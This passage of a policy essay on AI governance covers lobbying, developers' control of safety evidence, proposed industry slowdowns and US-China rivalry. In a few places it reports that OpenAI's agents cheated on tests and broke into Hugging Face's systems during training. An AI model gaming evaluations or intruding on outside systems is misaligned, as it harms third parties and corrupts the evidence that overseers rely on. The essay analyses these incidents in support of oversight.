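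American agencies invite public comments before they make many rules, and companies might overwhelm them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on 2,664 substantial comments about 40 government proposals and requests for information on AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations.

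Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for capture through public comments alone. Comments are the most open channel, and the finding is much weaker evidence about private meetings. A company with direct access to a senator may not bother to cite evidence in a public comment. Counting citations also doesn't show which comments officials believed. The researchers mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

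*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying reduced the chance of a 2009 bill to cap American emissions becoming law from 55% to 42%. The paper uses share prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, and then compares those companies' lobbying. The effect is large for such an important law, but if the estimate is right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing in an already closely divided Congress even if nobody had lobbied.

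Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI, and the three decisions give mixed evidence. Companies got a veto when they needed to persuade only one governor. They lost badly when they needed the Senate to pass something new and unpopular. In the EU they needed majorities among both the member states and the members of Parliament, and they got most of a delay that many governments also wanted. This fits a modest version of the claim, that companies are better at stopping or postponing rules than at getting the rules they want, and do best when officials already half agree.

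AI companies also disagree with one another about regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but by June 2026 groups that wanted safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections, against $22 million on the other side, according to Fortune (2026). Like DuPont, a company can want rules because it is ready for them and its competitors are not, and some AI companies have proposed limits on their own models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. Rules can protect large companies from small ones, and Stigler would have expected a company to ask for such rules. But SB 53 is a poor example of this because its main duties apply only to large companies.

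Some governments would favour growth even without industry lobbying. Before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Many of these governments have no large AI company to lobby them. They want clinics, schools and jobs, and they worry about being left behind. Lobbyists can still use that worry, and years of company promises about AI have probably contributed to it, so the influence of lobbying is hard to separate completely from governments' own priorities.

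Voters limit what lobbying can achieve. According to Stan, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Voters' anger was mostly about electricity, water, noise and jobs. It may lead to stricter rules on where companies build without making legislators more interested in what the assessors wrote about losing control of AI agents.

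Officials also need to talk to companies, because companies know how their models work and what a proposed test would involve. A regulator that refused all contact would write worse rules, perhaps with a threshold that misses the dangerous models. Wei and his co-authors therefore recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stricter disclosure, rather than keeping companies out. An agency needs its own engineers to check a lobbyist's claim that a safety test is impossible.

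## Company incentives and control of the evidence

An agency's engineers can check a company's claim about a model only if the company lets them test the model. Even a developer that never lobbies decides which tests to run on its models and which results to publish, and its investments affect how much a country would lose by limiting AI.

### How assessments depend on developers

A developer can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by running a trial with human volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, describes a design in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, with and without access to the model. Researchers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

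In such a trial, the company picks the novices, the steps, the time limit and the model version, and it decides how large an improvement is worrying. Even an honest company could get a reassuring result just by giving the novices a week instead of two months. The company can then publish the whole study, one paragraph or nothing, and assessors can weigh only what it publishes.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The warning applies to newer methods too. Researchers can train a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest, but the Panel notes that outsiders may need deeper access to a closed model to check such a classifier on it. Developers also hold the records of how people use their models after release, and they have no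 common standard for analysing these records while protecting users' privacy.

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel relies on the kind of evidence it warns about. The Panel bases its claims about capabilities largely on benchmark scores and on forecasts, such as how quickly agents are becoming able to finish longer tasks, and it does not explain how it corrects for the sources of this evidence. Tucker and colleagues call the evidence "developer-produced and developer-adjacent", which is fair only if "developer-adjacent" is read broadly. The estimate of task length comes from METR, and the research group Epoch AI supplied the data for the report's main chart of scores. Neither sells frontier models, but METR can test an unreleased model only when a developer agrees, so the criticism is partly justified.

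The Panel could correct for some of this by considering which way a company would want to mislead. High scores in mathematics help to sell a model, so developers have reason to exaggerate them. They have much less reason to invent a break-in by their own agents, which makes OpenAI's July disclosure fairly good evidence. But danger can also help to sell a model, since one that is too dangerous to release sounds very capable. No correction can recover results that a company never published.

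*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter from current and former staff of the two companies. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to tell governments. California and the EU have since strengthened those obligations, though mostly by requiring companies to describe and summarise their own tests.

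### Industry's share of AI research

Companies build about nine in ten notable AI models, but they write a much smaller share of the research papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large models behind most current AI. Academic institutions published 4,851 and companies published 1,425, or about 22% of the total. Even so, Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

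*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that companies funded 0.6% of papers at the top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The recent fall may reflect a move to cheaper and faster ways of publishing rather than a decline in research. Papers funded by large technology companies also receive more citations, so the 9% share probably understates these companies' influence.

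University teams can study a frontier model once its developer sells access, but they usually cannot afford to train one. The American government budgeted $1.5 billion for non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies also influence which subjects are researched. *Research Integrity* reports that corporate researchers focus more on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. It attributes this to the profit motive. The skew does little damage to the study of loss of control, where governments most need work done before release. It matters more when a government wants to know how a hiring system treats applicants, because an assessment that does no new research can only report that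 the evidence is thin.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel covers everyday harms in much less depth than catastrophic risks. They link this to the research interests of its prominent members. The four members who work for technology companies may also have influenced the coverage. Even if every member were neutral, the supply of research would explain some of the difference.

### What Exxon knew

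Oil companies also studied the dangers of their own product. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they showed warming of about 0.2°C per decade, much the same as independent scientists' projections. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

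Exxon could cast doubt on climate science but could not keep the evidence to itself. Charles Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano since 1958, governments had weather stations and satellites, and universities had their own climate models. Some of the projections in Exxon's files came from outside scientists. The IPCC therefore did not need Exxon's help to reach its conclusions.

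Nobody outside a developer can measure an unreleased model in this way. Hugging Face could examine its own systems for signs of a break-in but could not see the tests in which OpenAI's agents had cheated. If an AI company behaved as Exxon did, assessors might not find out for years that its private findings contradicted its public statements.

The comparison is less worrying for released models, because thousands of outsiders can test them, and anyone can examine an open-weight model in detail. A developer has the most control over the evidence about models that it uses only internally or shares with a few chosen partners, and these models are now often the most capable.

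Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that independent evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier developers, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Such access would let outsiders see tests that a company had decided not to publish. How much governments learned would depend on whether the evaluators could report what they saw without the company's permission, and whether the company could end their access.

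### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a model for six months of safety work. The figures are invented and show one company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival delays | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 10 | 4 |
| Company continues | 14 | 8 |

If the rival delays, the company earns more by continuing because it takes some of the rival's customers. The company also earns more by continuing if the rival does the same. Both therefore continue and earn 8 each, perhaps after some expensive accidents, although both would have preferred to delay and earn 10 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this dilemma in its headline.

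A fine of more than $4 billion for continuing would lead the company to stop, whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. So a company can sincerely want a rule that stops it from doing what it would otherwise do, but the rule works only if somebody checks compliance and the penalty is large enough.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that such pressure could start a race to the bottom, in which models develop faster than their safeguards, and suggests that companies collaborate on safety research. Many people who build the models share this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,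 OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than a pause, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei was among those who signed.

In the United States, competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so even companies that trust one another may need the government's permission to set a common limit.

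### The proposals of late 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios. By mid-July Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed call for regulation (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI then disclosed the break-ins. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

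Those who agreed that development should be slower still had to decide how to measure it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November Pachocki suggested perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that they are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

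On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the measure in a wider proposal to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

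Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

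The last objection is probably the most serious. Developers first train a model on text and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. Loss measures only the first stage. A company that had reached the limit could put all its effort into the second stage, and its models would keep getting more capable without changing the official measure. California's computing threshold has a similar weakness, but perplexity at least reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of computing power leaves out.

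According to Kaplan, Pachocki wanted each developer to adopt the common limits individually. That may be an attempt to avoid trouble with competition law, but it brings back the problem in the example above, since a company can drop a promise it made alone. A statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September had called for a firmer framework that developers would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. OpenAI's proposal does not yet meet either condition.

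### The leaders who disagree

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reject a coordinated slowdown, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Zuckerberg says people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so every developer already has a strong reason to align its models. He points out that Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Huang thinks companies should pause when they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and he sees no need for new laws.

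Zuckerberg is in effect saying that the numbers in the bottom row of the example are too high, because customers would punish a company that rushed. That is plausible when a shopping agent buys the wrong shoes, but much less plausible when the harm falls on people who are not customers. OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and tests, before anyone could have refused to buy them, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them. Zuckerberg also mentions liability, which covers outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay.

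Amodei made a different argument about costs at the same conference as Huang. He said companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If that is roughly right, AI developers would still have plenty to sell if progress slowed.

The supporters disagree on the details. Altman says that pacing would still allow rapid progress. Hassabis wants a standards body, probably with industry funding, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, suggests that competitors test one another's models for a week or two before release, because they have the expertise and an incentive to keep one another honest. However, they would also have an incentive to find reasons to delay a rival's release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft likes the idea of embedded evaluators but objects to a handful of organisations controlling the process.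 *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, published in The Information, predicts that it will be hard to get all of them to accept one scheme.

### Sincere, self-serving or both

The best evidence of companies' sincerity is what they have given up. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. When Pachocki published the company's perplexity figures, he acknowledged that they would help competitors. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks, so OpenAI's disclosure may have made Anthropic's easier.

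In its late 2025 post *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had already asked frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and raised the possibility of slowing the whole field, so the idea was not a sudden response to bad publicity either.

The sceptics also have evidence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the November proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Brockman, who co-wrote it, also helps to fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had pointed to this contradiction in April, in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), although he also thought that OpenAI's policy ideas had improved. A company may also sacrifice little by pausing at the right moment. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes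 that while Altman was discussing a pause with staff, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Less training would have freed some of that power for paying customers.

Many people suspect that the leading AI companies want to lock in their lead, but whether a limit would do that depends on its design. A rule that requires expensive safeguards can protect large companies from small ones, while a ceiling on capability helps the companies that are behind, because the leaders have to stop while the others catch up. Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown even though Meta would gain from such a ceiling. Huang's position is easier to explain by self-interest, since Nvidia sells chips to developers, who would need fewer of them in a slowdown.

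The level at which OpenAI sets the first limit would therefore reveal a lot about its motives. If OpenAI proposes a limit that would stop its own next model, it is offering to give up money. A limit well above anything it plans to build would not restrict it and might discourage governments from setting a stricter one. An insincere company would also have reason to avoid penalties for violations and an outside checker with the power to publish. The auditors promised in the White House accord could provide early evidence, depending on what companies let them see. Another test is whether OpenAI and its executives support a bill that turns the limits into law, or pay for campaigns against the legislators who propose it.

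A company may believe the danger is real and also prefer the remedy that costs it least, as DuPont did. The company's motive hardly matters to a government writing an enforceable law, as long as the law sets the right limit. It matters far more when the limit is voluntary, because only the company's willingness keeps it in force.

### Investment and the cost to governments

Companies make restraint harder for governments by investing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. AI accounts for most of the growth, though not all of the spending is for AI. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years, as The Next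 Web reported in October.

A limit on frontier models would have cost less before anyone signed those contracts. The same limit today could leave lenders with bad loans and towns with half-empty data centres, and both would complain to their representatives. The evidence dilemma is therefore worse than the harm from AI alone would suggest, because acting becomes more expensive while a government waits for better evidence.

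The effect on the economy is smaller than the amount of spending would imply. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the related rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Losing all of that would hurt the economy but would not cause a depression. A limit on new frontier models would not cause the whole loss, since companies would still need data centres to run their existing models.

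Share prices are a bigger problem, because they depend on what investors expect AI to become. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and ended the day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. When a private company loses value, the losses fall on its founders, its staff and a few funds, but ordinary savers and pension funds can also own shares in a listed company, so voters can lose money if a rule halves the share price.

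A stock market listing may also bring out information about dangerous models that safety laws do not yet require companies to disclose. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue if they were misled. Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic, so they can't easily vote out managers who slow down for safety. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff.

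Countries without an AI industry face a milder version of the same pressure. The UN Panel warns that AI is concentrated in a few companies, but it also encourages countries to attract private investment in computing and suggests that a proposed Global Fund on AI could help. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such a fund would deepen dependence if the dominant companies supplied its money, chips or models. Even a domestically owned data centre may run on Nvidia chips and OpenAI models. A government that hopes for such a project has a reason to be lenient with the companies involved, even if they never ask it to.

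## Rivalry between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments may fail to act on a danger from AI even when both believe it is real. One reason is that no higher authority can punish either of them for breaking an agreement, whereas two AI companies that would both rather slow down can ask a government to fine whichever one cheats. Another is that each government cares how much the other gains from a deal.

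### Relative gains

A government that looks only at absolute gains will accept any agreement that leaves its own country better off, but one that looks at relative gains may refuse such an agreement if it helps a rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that concern about relative gains often stops states from cooperating when both would benefit, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger opponent later.

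Suppose the United States and China are considering whether to share their methods for making AI models hard to misuse. Suppose also that China's methods are weaker, so the deal would be worth 5 points to China and 2 to the United States. If American officials subtract half a point for each point by which China's gain exceeds their own, they value the deal at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and accept it. If they subtract a full point, they value it at 2 − 3 = −1 and refuse, although it would have made Americans safer.

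Grieco's critics thought he had overstated the problem. In 1991 Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter less when many states take part, and Robert Powell argued that they matter mainly when a state could use its gains to attack. Neither point offers much reassurance about AI, because the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, and a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an army as to a bank.

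Governments may also talk to a rival to learn how they compare with it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese negotiators can also read this argument, which is unlikely to encourage them to be open.

### A two-state example

Suppose each of two states can restrain its AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If either state races, it may also cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10, and both governments believe the probability of this is *q*. The table shows one state's average payoff.

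| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 − 10*q* |
| State races | 4 − 10*q* | 1 − 10*q* |

If the rival restrains itself, racing is worth less than restraint once *q* is above 10%. If the rival races, racing is always worth 1 more than restraint, because the risk of disaster exists either way. A state therefore races regardless of its rival's choice when *q* is below 10%, and prefers to match that choice when *q* is above 10%.

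An assessment that raises both governments' estimates from 5% to 20% therefore makes an agreement possible. At 5%, a state whose rival restrained would still race, because racing would be worth 3.5 and restraint only 3. At 20%, it would restrain, because racing would be worth only 2. But if its rival raced, it would get −2 by restraining and −1 by racing too.

A state should therefore restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. With these numbers, its confidence must exceed 1/(10*q*). This threshold is much higher if governments care about relative gains. In the last column below, each government counts half of any lead over the other as an extra gain and half of any lag as an extra loss.

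| Believed probability of disaster | Confidence needed, own results only | Confidence needed, with relative gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 20% | 50% | No level is enough |
| 40% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% |

Better evidence of danger lowers the confidence a government needs in the other side, but the government always needs some. That confidence has to come from trust or from verifying what the other side is doing.

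The example assumes that the two states are alike, choose once and at the same time, and face no third country that might race instead. It also assumes that joint restraint removes the danger completely. In reality, the governments can watch and respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier, but there are other developers, which makes it harder. The most questionable assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the probability of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, a state that cared only about its own results would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

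Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Beijing put the risk at 20% and Washington put it at 5%, Washington would race, and Beijing would expect this and race too. A shared assessment has an advantage over a secret intelligence estimate because each government knows that the other has received the same findings. The advantage is smaller if one of them has publicly rejected the assessors.

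### The American record

The United States supported the first International AI Safety Report, which named the Department of Commerce among its backers. The Biden administration had made that commitment, and the report came out nine days after President Trump took office. The American government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed. It did not explain why, but it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement weeks before, so it may have been avoiding international commitments in general rather than objecting to anything in the text.

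The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus, but the United States objected to it when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no, against 117 in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

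The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations record. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Lovelace also said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

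The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the complaint is wrong about its powers. It makes more sense as a worry that governments could use an authoritative UN report to argue for binding rules. The remark about competition is nearly a textbook statement of concern over relative gains. But rivalry with China can't be the whole explanation, because the same administration withdrew from the IPCC, where AI was not at stake. America's European allies also face the same Chinese competition, yet they voted for the Panel. Some of them still wanted it to earn their trust. Britain, for example, urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

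The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. Sending her gave the United States representation without suggesting that Washington attached much importance to the meeting.

President Trump's statements changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Ten days later, hosting Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) calls that day the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Within a week Trump signed the White House accord with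 AI companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

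Trump moved from denying the danger to accepting voluntary measures against it, which corresponds to a higher *q* in the example. His concern about China did not change. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he would accept them only if the United States kept up with China. The assessments may have indirectly affected his view of the danger, but they contain nothing to reassure him about what China would do.

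### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, between the vote in New York and the meeting in Geneva, the American government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to suspend two Anthropic models for 18 days. This was a more severe restriction than any government had placed on its own industry in response to an assessment. However, the administration acted on security grounds, and no public evidence links its order to either assessment.

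The order restrained one of the best American developers without any promise from China to do the same. This looks like a mistake on the numbers in the example because they count restraint as a loss of position, but an export control is meant to protect a country's position by denying a capability to its opponents. A government that cares about relative gains may therefore willingly restrict a model if it thinks foreigners would benefit more from it than its own citizens. Rivalry then favours restraint, at least while the rival has nothing equivalent.

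The order also hurt friendly countries, whose companies lost access. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued on 1 July that it had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A foreign ministry that saw Washington switch off two models might well prefer a Chinese open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it once it has been downloaded.

### China's position

China voted for the UN Panel. Its representative urged the Panel's members to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to develop AI) as a "core issue", and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The bloc of developing countries, which China usually negotiates alongside, wants the same.

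The Panel has two Chinese members. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory, and Haitao Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomed the Panel's report as a positive and pragmatic start. It praised the report's attention to poorer countries and pointed out that the report recognises the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as an important part of the world's supply of open-weight AI. It also listed subjects for early study, including export controls on chips, independent testing and international ways of verifying who is liable when AI agents cause damage.

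Fudan is a state university, and its commentary is only weak evidence of what the government thinks. But it helps explain why Beijing sacrifices little by supporting the Panel. A report finding that three quarters of the leading computing power is in the United States is useful to a government that complains about American chip controls. China may also sincerely want the science, but outsiders cannot yet tell, because it has not had to give up much to support the Panel.

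At home, Chinese leaders take catastrophic risk seriously in public statements. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The national AI Safety Governance Framework covers such risks but is only guidance. The binding rules, which since 2023 have required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities, deal mainly with content, including banned political content. China has shown that it can make developers test models before release, and it could presumably require tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way.

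### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

China is also building its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, so at first it will probably offer members technology and training rather than rules for frontier models.

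The corresponding American group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, the metals that many electronic parts need. Its declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. These figures are from Tanner and colleagues.

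The two groups compete for countries that depend on AI from elsewhere, and neither exists to act on a scientific assessment. A government that hopes for Chinese training or American chips may be as reluctant to ask for strict limits as one that hopes for a data centre. But the groups don't prevent anyone from using the Panel, and most countries can belong to one and still vote at the UN.

Pax Silica could help verify limits on the training of large models, although nobody designed it for that. To speed up deliveries, the State Department is funding a system to track shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Two governments that wanted to limit training would first need to know where the chips were. But China would be unlikely to accept records that only the United States kept.

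### What rivals managed during the Cold War

A stronger claim is that rival powers cannot respond together to scientific findings at all. The Cold War is a hard test of this claim because the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other less and traded far less than the United States and China do now.

In 1958 President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to have experts study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. They jointly concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, with inspections of suspicious sites, could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests. Talks began in October,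 and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years.

The experts' answer was only one cause of the pause, since Eisenhower was already looking for a way into such talks and the public was afraid of radioactive fallout. But he had made the talks depend on that answer, and it is hard to see how he could have offered a suspension if the experts had said that cheating was undetectable.

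The scientists' agreement did not last. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from their latest underground tests indicating that the network would confuse far more earthquakes with explosions than the experts had thought. American physicists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were trying to escape the ban. A second expert meeting late that year ended without agreement, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet scientists. By early 1963 the governments were arguing about whether to allow seven inspections a year or three.

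In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both leaders a reason to hurry. The treaty ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, since both countries kept testing weapons underground for decades.

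In terms of the example, the Geneva experts studied how confident each side could be that the other was complying. They did not try to raise *q*, because everyone knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous. The two AI assessments concentrate on the danger and on safeguards within companies. An expert study of what the United States and China could verify about each other's AI might do more for an agreement between them than another warning, even a well-founded one.

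An agreement on AI would probably be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A nuclear blast spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but training a model leaves nothing comparable. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect, AI resembles the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out.

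The second case concerns air pollution in Europe. In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from foreign factories and power stations was making Scandinavian lakes acidic, and a study by Western countries in the 1970s confirmed that the pollution crossed borders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had proposed European cooperation on the environment, mostly to improve relations with the West. In November 1979 more than 30 countries from both blocs, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a convention on long-range air pollution.

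At first the agreement required very little. Governments promised to try to reduce pollution "as far as possible", without setting figures or dates. But the agreement also supported a shared network of monitoring stations, which governments used to work out how much pollution each country sent to the others. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut by 30% either their total sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders. The Soviet Union signed, helped by the option to cut only cross-border pollution and by winds that mostly blew its pollution away from Western Europe. The United States and Britain, which faced higher costs, did not sign. The Western allies were therefore divided, and national costs explain the split better than the Cold War does.

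Sulphur emissions were an easy subject for the rival superpowers to cooperate on because they offered neither side a military advantage. The comparison with AI is therefore useful only for issues that confer little advantage, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

Both cases are successes, but the ban on biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme and ran it for nearly two decades, which is the outcome in the example where one state restrains itself and the other races.

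Rivalry limits what governments can include in a response, but it does not rule one out. Hostile governments have acted together when each could check the other's conduct, or when cheating would have brought no military advantage. A promise to stop training more powerful models currently meets neither condition.

### Current talks between Washington and Beijing

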